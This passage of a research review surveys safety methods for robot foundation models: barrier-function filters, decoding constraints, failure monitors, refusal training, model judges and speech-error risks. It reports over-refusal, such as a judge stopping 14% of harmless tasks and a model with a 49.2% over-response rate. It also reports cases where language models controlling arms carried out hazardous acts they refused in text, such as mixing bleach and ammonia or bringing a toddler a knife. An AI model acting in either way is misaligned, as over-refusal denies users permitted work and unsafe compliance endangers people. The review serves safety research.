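The tests with hazard categories that GPT-4 proposed after training add little evidence, because at least 95% of those violations also fell under the trained categories. Hitting a door, for example, is a new label for a kind of collision that training already penalised. If the same overlap holds for FLaRe, at most 0.56 of its cost of 11.14 came from new hazards, about as much as SafeVLA's entire cost of 0.53. SafeVLA could therefore have produced much the same result without learning anything about new hazards. A better test would use a danger that none of the five training costs covers, such as driving through a spill or closing a drawer on someone's fingers.

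## Safety layers that act outside the policy

Safety training changes what a robot tends to do, but SafeVLA's safety violations still exceeded their limit under some new wordings and colours. A safety filter corrects dangerous actions after the policy has proposed them. If the filter never uses the instruction, a misread instruction cannot weaken it, which gives the strongest separation between safety and task success. Some filters, however, use the instruction to set their rules.

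### How a safety filter works

An engineer first chooses a safe set, the states that count as safe, and writes it as C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. The function h is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has at least one action u that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but only at a rate that falls to zero as it gets there. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's output.

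Suppose a robot at x = 0.8 metres is rolling towards a wall at x = 1. Let h = 1 − x, the remaining distance, and α(h) = 2h. At speed v the distance shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 2(1 − x), which allows 0.4 metres per second at the robot's current position. The filter cuts a policy output of 1.0 to 0.4 and leaves an output of 0.3 unchanged. The speed limit is the same whether the robot is fetching the right cup, fetching the wrong one or responding to gibberish, because the instruction does not appear in the inequality.

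If the robot always travels at the limit, its distance from the wall after t seconds is 0.2e^(−2t), which never reaches zero. More generally, a robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition stays in the set.

This guarantee depends on a correct model of how the robot moves. The calculation above assumes that the filter updates the speed continuously. If it updated only once a second, the robot would travel 0.4 metres before the next check and hit the wall. The guarantee also depends on correct perception. If the camera system places the wall at x = 1.3, the speed limit at x = 0.8 is 1.0 metres per second, so the filter changes nothing and the robot reaches the real wall at 0.6 metres per second.

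The robot's motors and brakes must also be able to carry out the correction, a requirement called control authority. A heavy robot moving at 1.0 metre per second needs half a metre to stop if it can slow by only 1 metre per second each second, so it cannot stop in the 0.2 metres available. Finally, a safe action must always exist. Standing still is safe in front of a wall, but a moving trolley could still hit the robot.

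### Filters that have to identify the target

A gripper must touch the object it picks up, so a filter that treated every object as an obstacle would block the task. Something has to determine which objects the robot may touch, and that step can reintroduce language errors.

*VLSA* introduces AEGIS, a filter that does use the instruction. A separate vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and identifies the most critical obstacle. AEGIS locates that object with depth cameras, fits an ellipsoid around it and another around the gripper, and uses the distance between the two ellipsoids as h.

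The team tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 scenarios made by adding obstacles to LIBERO tasks. AEGIS raised π0.5's share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and its success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success probably rose because, without the filter, the robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The team observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as unusually high ones, and the policy may then behave erratically.

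*VLSA* proves that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system picks the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it, yet 31% of episodes included a collision. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the system misjudged the obstacle's position. The software also discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as outliers, which could cut off a real part of the object, such as the neck of a bottle. The proof covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

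Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, identify the target without reading the instruction. They found that one attention head (a component that weights parts of the camera image) in π0.5 reliably indicates which object the arm is approaching. At each step, their filter treats everything except that object as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it treats everything as an obstacle, and if no safe action exists, it triggers an emergency stop.

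They compared their filter with a simplified version of AEGIS that takes the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The table averages their results over the four task groups in SafeLIBERO.

| Filter | Collisions, fixed obstacle | Success, fixed obstacle | Collisions, moving obstacle | Success, moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 56% | 76% | 69% |
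| Obstacle located once | 21% | 70% | 71% | 64% |
| Target and obstacles updated every step | 27% | 69% | 27% | 69% |

Locating the obstacle only once was almost useless when the obstacle moved, even if its starting position was known exactly. Frequent position updates matter in a home, where people and pets also move.

The two designs should respond differently to behaviour substitution. Suppose the instruction is "put the wine bottle on the rack", but the robot reaches for a bowl. Park and colleagues' filter would exempt the bowl, because the policy's attention is on it, and would keep the gripper away from the bottle. The robot would do the wrong task, but probably without breaking anything. AEGIS would guard the single object its vision-language model chose for the bottle task, which may not be in the way of the bowl task. A filter that interpreted the instruction correctly and guarded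 every object the instruction didn't mention would stop the robot from grasping the bowl, but if it misinterpreted the instruction, it would guard the wrong objects. These are predictions from the designs, since neither team tested unfamiliar instructions.

There is little evidence from physical robots for this kind of filter. *VLSA* reports avoided collisions on two tasks, shown on video. Cui and colleagues describe a single case in which π0 knocked over a fragile bottle when it ran without a filter, but went around the bottle and finished the task when it ran with one.

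### Filters with rules fixed in advance

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, add a layer called ATACOM to the output of an existing policy. It calculates

a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s)·a_policy,

where s is the state of the robot. The matrix B(s) reshapes the policy's action so that it moves the robot only in directions that respect the constraints. The drift term compensates for motion that happens without any command, and the error term pushes the robot back if a disturbance has carried it past a limit. The instruction affects only a_policy, not the correction.

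The constraints include joint limits, the edges of the workspace and boxes around obstacles. Spheres along the arm represent its shape, so the layer protects against collisions by the arm as well as the gripper. The layer updates 60 times per second and the policy 15 times, so the layer can correct an action while the robot is still carrying it out.

Tölle and colleagues tested the layer on a physical arm controlled by π0 and asked to put fruit or balls into a box. Without the layer, the arm often hit the table in the easiest task and knocked over obstacles in the other two. With the layer, every trajectory was safe, and the average success rate stayed about the same. Success rose in the easiest task, because the arm no longer disturbed its own grasp by hitting the table, and fell noticeably in the most cluttered one. Successful episodes took 25 seconds on average, up from 23 without the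 layer.

They also used ATACOM with Octo, another general-purpose policy, to play air hockey. In 500 simulated episodes per training stage, ATACOM prevented violations without reducing success. An earlier paper by the team, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025), found that without ATACOM, the policy's violations grew as training continued, even though all the demonstrations were safe.

ATACOM does not take the instruction as input, but its set-up still depends on the task. The team drew the obstacle boxes by hand, and someone has to leave out the object the robot is meant to pick up. A cardboard box beside a tennis ball is an obstacle if the robot is told to fetch the ball, but not if it is told to move the box. Joint limits and a rule against hitting the table can stay the same for every instruction.

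*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) intervenes while the policy is choosing its next action. Navigation policies such as SPOC give each possible action a score. SafeDec uses a simple model of wheeled motion to predict where each action would take the robot, then checks the predicted path against a rule written in signal temporal logic. The hard version sets the probability of any action that breaks the rule to zero. The soft version only lowers it, so the robot still has an option if the motion model is slightly wrong.

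Kapoor and colleagues tested SafeDec on three policies, using three rules about the robot's position. The first keeps the robot out of marked regions, the second forbids it to enter one region before visiting another, and the third forbids it to return to a region it has left. Without SafeDec, the robot obeyed the rule in 71% to 84% of episodes. The hard version raised this to 100% in every test but lowered task success by 1 to 10 percentage points. With the soft version, the robot obeyed the rule in 83% to 96% of episodes, and task success fell by at most 6.5 points. A simpler filter, which replaced forbidden actions with a default such as turning on the spot, also reached 100%, but task success was up to 5 points lower than with the hard version.

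SafeDec can also be combined with safety training. Adding its hard version to SafeVLA cut the combined cost for fragile and dangerous objects from 0.205 to 0.015, while success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%. SafeVLA alone was no better than FLaRe on these two hazards, at 0.205 against 0.192. The filter therefore helped most with hazards that are rare in training but easy to mark on a map, where the SafeVLA paper's own results had given little evidence of improvement.

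SafeDec's rule checker does not use the instruction, so a garbled request cannot disable it. But a roboticist must write the rules, and the checker needs an accurate estimate of where the robot is. It cannot detect a spill that nobody has marked. Its guarantee also assumes the motion model is correct, although random errors of 1 centimetre and 1 degree per step reduced compliance only slightly.

### When no good action is available

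All these filters need a safe action to fall back on. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested how often the policy itself supplies one. At each decision, the filter ran the policy's proposed action chunk in an exact copy of the simulator. If the chunk led to a violation, the filter tried 15 alternatives from the same policy and picked the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all of them were unsafe, it also tried lifting the gripper, either straight up or up and away from the nearest object.

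With this perfect foresight, π0.5's share of violation-free episodes on LIBERO-10 rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. But in 43% to 44% of cases where the proposed chunk was unsafe, all 64 samples from the policy were unsafe too. Trying only the two lifting motions, without ranking alternatives, recovered most of the improvement. A filter therefore cannot rely on the policy to propose a safe movement and needs its own.

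No physical robot has an exact simulation of the world. When Bolla added position errors with a median of 3.18 millimetres, the filter lost 70% of its safety gain on one group of tasks and 34% on another. Learned substitutes for the simulator recognised dangerous situations well, but within a given situation they were barely better than chance at identifying the safer actions.

A safe action can also fail to advance the task. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that a filter that always picks the closest safe action can hold the robot at the edge of an obstacle without guiding it around. In the wall example, if the target is on the other side, the policy keeps driving the robot forward and the filter keeps slowing it down. The paper proposes keeping the hard safety condition and adding a preference for actions that lead around the obstacle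 and back to the task.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, posted in October, develop this idea into a general argument. They define a "safe dead end" as an action that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy no chance of completing the task safely. In its simplest form, their ideal rule scores each action a by

π(a) × P(safe completion | a),

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and the second factor is the chance that the policy then finishes the task within the safety limit. Suppose the policy gives action A a probability of 0.6 and action B 0.3, and the chances of safe completion are 0.1 and 0.8. A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.24, so the robot should choose B, even if both are safe right now.

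A robot cannot calculate the second factor exactly, so the paper's practical method, VICS-G, uses clues such as whether the same movement has just failed or caused a collision. It intervenes only when it finds such a warning sign, and it never retrains the policy. The table gives results for three of the paper's six tests on Safety-CHORES. "Soft filter" is the paper's adaptation of the soft version of SafeDec, and the last column is average cost divided by average episode length.

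| Task and policy | Method | Success | Cost | Steps | Cost per 100 steps (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, task training only | No filter | 78.0% | 7.97 | 92 | 8.6 |
| | Soft filter | 67.5% | 0.93 | 71 | 1.3 |
| | VICS-G | 75.5% | 3.39 | 92 | 3.7 |
| Fetching, task training only | No filter | 48.8% | 15.05 | 134 | 11.2 |
| | Soft filter | 30.8% | 2.97 | 96 | 3.1 |
| | VICS-G | 51.2% | 10.78 | 133 | 8.1 |
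| Fetching, SafeVLA | No filter | 57.0% | 3.47 | 114 | 3.0 |
| | Soft filter | 36.6% | 1.74 | 108 | 1.6 |
| | VICS-G | 55.8% | 3.01 | 114 | 2.6 |

Nguyen and colleagues report cost, completion and episode length together because a robot can lower its cost by stopping early. The soft filter shortened episodes, but cost per step also fell by 47% to 85%. Shorter episodes therefore probably explain only part of the improvement, unless the robot tended to stop just before it would have got stuck.

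Which method is better depends on how much the task matters. In one episode that the team selected, the robot had to find an apple. Without a filter, it failed at a cost of 23. The soft filter ended the episode early at a cost of 3, and VICS-G reached the apple at a cost of 11. Someone who cares mainly about protecting the furniture would prefer the soft filter's result.

Feasible-future decoding also makes safety depend on the task, since "safe completion" has no meaning without one. If the instruction is impossible, every action has a zero chance of safe completion, so the ideal rule gives no guidance. VICS-G keeps the policy's own action when no candidate passes its checks, which makes it a poor safeguard against an impossible request. A fixed rule such as "stay out of the hot zone" would still work.

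### Monitors that stop a failing episode

Another kind of safety layer is a monitor that detects signs of failure and stops the robot. It can act only after observing part of the failure, whereas the gate against unintended starts acts before the arm moves.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to detect failures from a VLA's internal activations. The network is trained on successful and failed episodes and produces a failure score at each step. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. On simulated tasks that were not in the training data, a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

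The team set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successes to limit how often a new success triggers a false alarm. The method does not limit how many failures the detector misses. It also assumes that new episodes resemble the earlier ones, but the team calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones.

Darwish and colleagues propose an attention monitor that measures, at each step, how much of the policy's visual attention goes to the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the gripper and everything else. It compares this pattern with the pattern from a successful run of the same kind of task, allowing for differences in speed. If the two stay too different for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot.

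In a replay of recorded episodes in which four policies received paraphrased instructions, the monitor would have stopped 87% to 100% of failures, depending on the policy, and 3% to 5% of successes. It would have stopped the failures at median times of 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second episode. The monitor depends heavily on language. A language model first converts the request into a standard form and rejects requests it classifies as unsafe or impossible, and the attention measure then needs the names of the right objects. If the language model misinterprets the request, the monitor compares the robot with the wrong example.

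Stopping helps only if the harm has not already happened. If hazards were spread evenly over failing episodes, the monitor would prevent about 39% of them for OpenVLA and 72% for π0.5, judging by the time it saves. It cannot stop the robot in the first 5 seconds, and a glass can fall in less than a second. In one example from *SAFE* on a physical arm, the alarm came after an object had slipped out of the gripper. The robot must also be safe once it stops, and it may not be if it is holding a hot pan.

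A monitor may miss some of the dangerous failures. Darwish and colleagues found that in most of the undetected failures, the policy attended to the right object but physically missed it. In their test with new instructions, failed grasps tipped over the wine bottle.

Both detectors learn to recognize successful behavior rather than safe behavior, so they protect people only to the extent that dangerous behavior also leads to task failure. They do not flag a robot that completes its task but breaks things along the way. About two fifths of π0.5's unsafe episodes on RoboCasa-365 were successes, so even a detector that stopped every failure before any harm occurred would not have prevented them.

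## When the meaning of the instruction decides what is safe

A robot can hand a knife to a baby without bumping into anything. A collision filter would allow every movement, and a monitor trained on successful runs would detect nothing unusual. To avoid this harm, a robot has to recognise what the objects are, who is nearby and what the request would lead to. Policies trained only on harmless tasks do not learn to do this, and as they get better at those tasks, they also get better at similar harmful ones. Training on examples of refusal has worked well for the hazards researchers have tested.

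### The same motion with a different meaning

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026) is a simulated benchmark that pairs tasks with the same type of movement but different meanings, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. Each hazardous scene has harmless "twins" with the same room and starting conditions. Only an object or a destination changes, along with the matching words in the instruction. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. The benchmark has 51 hazardous scenarios, covering food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, electricity and personal injury, and the main experiments use ten pairs.

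The twin tasks help to distinguish refusal from lack of skill. If a robot fails to put the power bank on the stovetop, it may have refused or it may have dropped it. If it regularly puts the power bank on the tray, lack of skill is a less likely explanation for the failure on the stovetop.

When an instruction is hazardous, completing the task causes harm, so a high success rate is bad. *LEASH* (2026), another robot safety benchmark, therefore counts a timely refusal of an unsafe task as a safe success.

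Chen, Gao and colleagues record three stages in each episode:

1. **Attempt:** the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object.
2. **Commit:** the gripper or the object enters a critical region, such as the space around the baby or just outside the socket.
3. **Success:** the robot completes the task, which in a hazardous scene means that the harm occurs.

A robot that stands still never reaches the first stage. A robot that carries a fork to a socket but fails to insert it reaches the second stage, though an ordinary success rate would make it look safe. The commit stage does not require the robot to be holding anything, so a robot that drops the knife and reaches towards the baby with an empty gripper also reaches that stage. The commit stage is therefore a better measure of what the robot was about to do than of how much danger it caused.

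### Four models trained only on safe tasks

The team fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the harmless tasks, with no hazardous instructions. They then ran each model in about 150 harmless and 150 hazardous episodes per task. The table averages their published results over the ten tasks.

| Model | Harmless task completed | Hazardous task attempted | Hazardous task committed | Hazardous task completed |
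|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 43% | 13% | 6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 70% | 44% | 22% |
| NORA | 28% | 69% | 50% | 23% |
| π0 | 36% | 80% | 61% | 33% |

As fine-tuning went on, π0 completed both harmless and hazardous tasks more often. Early on, it never managed to put a dangerous item, such as medication, into a drinking glass, but by the end it did so in 34% of episodes. Over the same period, its success at the harmless version of the stovetop task rose from 4% to 45%.

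OpenVLA-OFT completed the fewest hazardous tasks, which makes it look safest, but it also completed very few harmless ones. The four models were similar once their skill is taken into account, as each completed hazardous tasks at 82% to 91% of its rate for harmless ones. For π0, the two rates differed by about 3 percentage points, roughly the size of the sampling error, so it may have shown no caution.

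Completion rates can also rank models wrongly. When told to insert an object into an electrical outlet, NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but reached the commit stage more often (62% against 46%). Microwaving an egg looks like an exception, since π0 reached the commit stage in only 11% of episodes, compared with 35% for the harmless twin. The other three models also did worse with the egg. None of the models had any safety training, so the egg may just be harder to handle than the object it replaced.

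These results seem to conflict with Darwish and colleagues' test, in which four policies followed none of 24 feasible new instructions. The likely explanation is that a hazardous twin keeps the practised movement and changes one item. In some pairs, a robot could complete the hazardous task by repeating the movement it learned, without recognising that the object is now a knife. The baby is in equal danger either way, but a robot that misses the word needs different training from one that understands it and acts anyway. Running the hazardous scenes with an empty instruction would help distinguish these cases.

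### Teaching a robot to refuse

Chen, Gao and colleagues then used a motion planner to automatically generate one refusal example for each harmless demonstration, and added these examples to the training data. In each example, the robot receives a hazardous instruction, begins the harmless part of the task, approaches the relevant area and returns to its home position before the commit stage.

They tested π0 with and without this training on a physical arm, with 100 trials per instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip was disconnected and the cigarette was unlit.

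| Task | Harmless, safe-only training | Hazardous, safe-only training | Harmless, with refusal examples | Hazardous, with refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
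| **Average** | **46.0%** | **39.6%** | **47.4%** | **0.4%** |

After refusal training, the robot completed 2 hazards in 500 trials, down from 198, with no loss of average success on harmless tasks. In simulation, π0's commit rate on hazardous tasks fell from 61% to 6% while its success on harmless ones stayed at 36%, which suggests that the robot had learned to turn back and had not just become clumsier.

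This worked far better than Jang and colleagues' hold-still training did for absent objects, probably because HazardArena's refusal examples pair clear, feasible requests with turning back, which is the distinction the robot has to learn.

The tests do not show that the robot would refuse an unfamiliar hazard. The team generated the refusal examples from the same kinds of scenes they used for testing, and they report no results for hazards left out of training. A robot could do well by learning that "fork" and "power strip" together mean "go home", without learning what electricity does. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs whose harmless and hazardous versions were easy to confuse, such as handing different objects to a baby. π0's average of 4% hazardous completions over ten tasks could therefore include a rate as high as 40% on one of them.

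The examples also teach the robot to approach before it turns back. That is acceptable near a power strip, but when the task involves a knife and a baby, it would be better for the robot to leave the knife in the drawer.

### Using another model as a judge

A developer can have a vision-language model check each task instead of retraining the policy. Chen, Gao and colleagues gave a judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, the instruction, a camera image and a short label for the planned interaction, such as "insert" or "pour". If the judge output "refuse", the software held the arm still. It ran this check at the start of the task and again about every 20 steps.

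The judge caught 83% of hazardous scenes and wrongly stopped 14% of harmless ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every property hazard, because it classified throwing valuables in the bin as harmless. Without the image, it caught 92% of hazards but stopped 25% of harmless tasks. With only the image, it caught 24% of hazards. The judge therefore detected hazards mostly from the text, and the image helped it avoid false alarms.

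A false-alarm rate of 14% would be a serious nuisance at home. If one in every thousand requests is hazardous, the judge would block about 138 of the harmless ones and still have a 17% chance of missing the dangerous one. Other models also err towards caution. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a harm rate of 0.0% and an over-response rate of 49.2% in one of the paper's two test settings.

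The judge also assumes that the robot will do what it was told. If someone asks for the bowl on the plate and the policy turns on the stove instead, the judge is evaluating a task that the robot is not doing. It could detect the mistake from a later image, but each answer takes about three seconds.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

General-purpose language models can now control robot arms directly, without training for that robot. They also know a great deal about household dangers, which might lead them to refuse hazardous tasks. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) gave seven of these models five such tasks, including "put the can on the burner", where the can holds compressed air. The study varied only the form of each model's response.

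| What the model had to do | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Write a plan, after a prompt stating that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write step-by-step instructions for a user | 73% |
| Write code that controls the arm | 25% |
| Choose gripper movements from camera images | 19% |
| Choose gripper movements, with a list of the objects | 18% |

The large drop came when models went from describing a plan for a robot to controlling one. These figures are from simulation, but six of the models also controlled a physical arm in this way and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

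The recordings from the physical arm show several reasons why a model's knowledge did not stop it from acting. Most often, the model misidentified the object, as when two models described a baby doll as a bag. In other cases, it identified the objects but did not work out what would happen. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bottles of bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those. In the 174 runs where a model went ahead with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway, although it had refused every time in text. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, so these attempts are better evidence of inconsistency than of danger.

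*AGENTSAFE* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested nine vision-language models in a simulated home. The models often recognised a danger but did not account for it in their plans and actions.

Researchers differ on how much of the problem is perception. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that five Claude models were nearly always safe in written scenarios but often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. In a test designed to provoke failures, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Better perception would presumably help in such cases, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own, because telling the models in Sun and colleagues' simulation what the objects were did not increase refusals.

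It may help more to ask the model, before the robot first moves, whether it would carry out the instruction. GPT-6 Astra, the model that attempted every harmful task in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, declined every time when it was given the opening camera images from the same 15 trials and asked this question. It declined none of 15 harmless requests. During the robot trials, it mentioned harm in only 3 of 464 calls. In one of those, it noted that it should make sure no cats were around before putting out chocolate, but it never checked.

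With 15 cases, the true refusal rate could be as low as 80%. The hazards were also obvious from the wording of the instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) found that 13 language models often rejected clearly unsafe commands but struggled with risks that depended on the situation. Asking whether a task is safe before it starts would help less when a dangerous can looks like any other, and it would not help if a child walked in halfway through.

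People can also deliberately word requests to get around a robot's refusals, so good results with ordinary wording do not show that a robot will resist someone who intends harm.

### Safety rules written in ordinary language

An owner could also state a safety rule directly, such as "keep knives away from the baby". Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, studied such rules in HazardWorld, a set of grid worlds and simple simulated robot tasks. The cost C(s, a, x) and the limit on total cost both depend on x, the text of the rule, but the reward does not.

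The rules come in three forms. Some limit how often the agent may enter a kind of place, some set a minimum distance from an object, and some apply only after an event, such as not walking on water after walking on grass. One part of the network converts the text of a rule into a map of forbidden places and the number of violations allowed, and another part uses that map to choose actions. Yang and colleagues split the network this way so that the agent could learn a new task without relearning what the rules mean.

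Yang and colleagues tested this by changing the task and the wording together. In the grid world, the agent trained with 787 sentences stating rules and then faced 197 new sentences. A key that had been worth 3 points was now worth −3. The agent could learn from the new rewards but received no penalties for breaking rules. In the best cases, it earned 11 times the reward of earlier methods and reduced violations by a factor of 1.8. Yang and colleagues still considered the benchmark far from solved, especially with complex rules and detailed observations. The new sentences described the same underlying rules as in training, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could follow new rules.

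In this design, misreading the text is a safety failure. Suppose a rule allows five steps on lava, and the network recognises only half of the lava squares. The agent will stop after counting five steps on lava, when it has really taken about ten. Its count stays within the limit the whole time, so neither the agent nor its developer gets a warning.

A written rule can nevertheless protect against a misunderstood request if the robot processes the two separately. If the owner's rule about knives is x and today's request is l, misunderstanding l does not change C(s, a, x). The developer can also test a standing rule in hundreds of scenes before anyone relies on it, which is impossible for a request nobody has made yet. But a mistake in reading the rule will affect every request, including those the robot understands.

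### Misheard and ambiguous commands

Most people will probably speak to household robots, so the robots will receive transcripts that may contain errors. *When Robots Mishear Us* simulated speech recognition errors in two existing sets of safety tests, including *SafeAgentBench* (2024), which runs an agent's plans for hazardous tasks in a simulated home. The errors led some models to accept and carry out harmful instructions. For example, if a recogniser replaced "knife" with a harmless word, a model could lose the cue it needed to refuse, but later steps might still lead it to the knife.

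A small transcription error can matter more than a large one if it changes an important word. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) changed transcripts for voice assistants that operate software tools. Changing a number or a negation lowered the share of correct actions by 22 to 26 percentage points, while matched changes to less important words lowered it by 1 to 3 points. These assistants did not control robots, but the same kinds of words matter in a kitchen. If the recogniser drops "don't" from "don't put the pan on the stove", the robot receives a clear, feasible and apparently harmless request. Neither a gate that blocks nonsense nor a judge that reads only the transcript would stop it.

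Other errors make a robot fail at something it can do. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in 100% of episodes when told to "switch on the stove" but in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". This kind of error is often safe in itself, and any danger comes from what the robot does instead.

Even a perfect transcript may leave out information the robot needs. The meaning of "Give her that one" depends on who is speaking and where they are pointing. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) identifies acting on such ambiguous references and following a bystander's words as the main decision risks for robots that listen. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, ambiguous commands were among the few wording changes that sharply reduced safety.

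Asking the speaker to confirm would catch many of these errors, though people may stop listening carefully if the robot asks about everything. Confirmation makes the most sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as pouring or cutting.

A robot has no time to confirm "stop", so it needs to handle that command differently from others. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) found in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* that speech recognisers with good benchmark scores often fail on short, high-stakes utterances, though they tested only street names. *VoiceGuard* (2026), a voice interface for a wheelchair-mounted arm, processes "stop" on the device itself, while its other commands need a network connection. The prototype halted the arm on every stop command, but the speakers were laboratory staff using a fixed set-up, and it has not yet been tested with wheelchair users.

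### Which hazards require the instruction

Many hazards depend on what the objects are but not on the instruction. HazardArena's software detects the commit stage without using the instruction, for example by measuring how close the fork is to the socket. A robot that can recognise forks and sockets could follow the same rule under any instruction, including a garbled one. The state s then has to include what each object is as well as where it is, but the cost can remain c(s, a).

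| Hazard | What the robot has to know | Is the instruction needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a glass | Where the glass is | No |
| A fork enters a live socket | What the fork and socket are | No |
| A knife reaches a baby | What the knife is and who the baby is | No, but it gives earlier warning |
| A ring goes into the bin | Whether the owner wants to keep it | Yes |
| The robot heats a pan after "don't" | Exactly what the speaker said | Yes |

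Somebody has to think of a fixed rule about knives and babies in advance, and the rule may take effect only when the knife is already close to the baby. A robot that considers what the instruction means can refuse before it opens the drawer. A sensible design would use both the rule and the instruction, since the rule still works when the robot misunderstands the request.

No fixed rule is enough for the ring. An owner may want to throw away a cheap ring, and the camera image would look the same if the robot had misheard "clean" as "bin".

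## When leaving a task unfinished is itself dangerous

Stopping is not always a safe response to confusion. A robot that stands still will not knock over a glass or hand anyone a knife, but if it has just lit a burner, standing still can start a fire. This is a hazard of omission, a danger caused by not taking a needed action. Some household tasks include actions needed for safety, so a robot that fails the task may also leave a hazard behind.

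### "Never" rules and "eventually" rules

Suppose an episode passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_T. Two kinds of safety rule can apply to it:

- **Never Y:** Y(s_t) is false at every step t.
- **Eventually X:** X(s_t) is true at some step t.

If the robot does nothing and nothing else in the room changes, every state is the same as s_0. A "never Y" rule holds as long as Y was false at the start, but an "eventually X" rule fails unless X was already true. For example, if the owner went out with a burner on and the rule is that it must be off by the end, a robot that does nothing breaks the rule.

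Many household rules are conditional, such as the rule that if the robot lights the burner, it must later turn it off. Before the robot lights the burner, it can satisfy this rule by doing nothing, but afterwards it has to act. *SENTINEL* (2025) uses *linear temporal logic* for household safety rules. This notation can express the burner rule as G(lit → F off), where G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step".

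An "eventually" rule also needs a deadline, because otherwise the robot could delay forever without breaking it. Some tests use the end of the episode as the deadline. *SPOC* (2026), a planning benchmark unrelated to the navigation policy of the same name, requires the agent to turn off hazardous appliances within a set number of steps.

Suppose the instruction is "warm the soup", and a bottle of oil stands beside the burner. The task succeeds once the soup is hot. The "never" rule is that the burner must not be on while the oil is beside it. The "eventually" rule is that if the robot lights the burner, the burner must be off by the end. The table shows what happens if the robot stops for good after each step.

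| Last step before the robot stops | "Never" rule | "Eventually" rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept | Safe failure |
| Moves the oil away | Kept | Kept | Safe failure |
| Puts the pan on the burner | Kept | Kept | Safe failure |
| Lights the burner | Kept | Broken | Unsafe failure |
| Heats the soup | Kept | Broken | Unsafe success |
| Turns the burner off | Kept | Kept | Safe success |

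Moving the oil is a safety step, but a robot that never lights the burner can skip it without breaking a rule. If the robot lights the burner without first moving the oil, it immediately and permanently breaks the "never" rule. It can still satisfy the "eventually" rule at any time before the deadline.

A safety filter outside the policy can enforce the "never" rule by blocking the action that lights the burner, but it cannot enforce the "eventually" rule by blocking actions, because that rule requires an action the policy may never propose. A monitor that halts a failing robot while the burner is on can even cause a violation of the "eventually" rule.

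Neither rule mentions the instruction, so a designer can still score safety without it by adding a penalty for hazards left at the end. But following the "eventually" rule takes skill, since the robot has to find the knob and turn it. A robot can also need that skill because it misunderstood the instruction. When a policy lights the stove without being asked, as OpenVLA did in Darwish and colleagues' tests, it has to turn the stove off even though the instruction doesn't say to.

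A less capable robot may avoid this problem. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested VLAs on simulated household hazards and found that they caused little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. A robot that cannot light a burner will not leave one on, but it becomes dangerous if it learns to light burners before it can reliably turn them off.

### Household tasks with safety steps

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents take these steps. It has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks, including fire, food contamination and water damage. The agent is a vision-language model that looks at images of the room and chooses one ready-made skill at a time, such as "open" or "wipe". The simulator carries out the skill, so the benchmark tests planning but not motor control.

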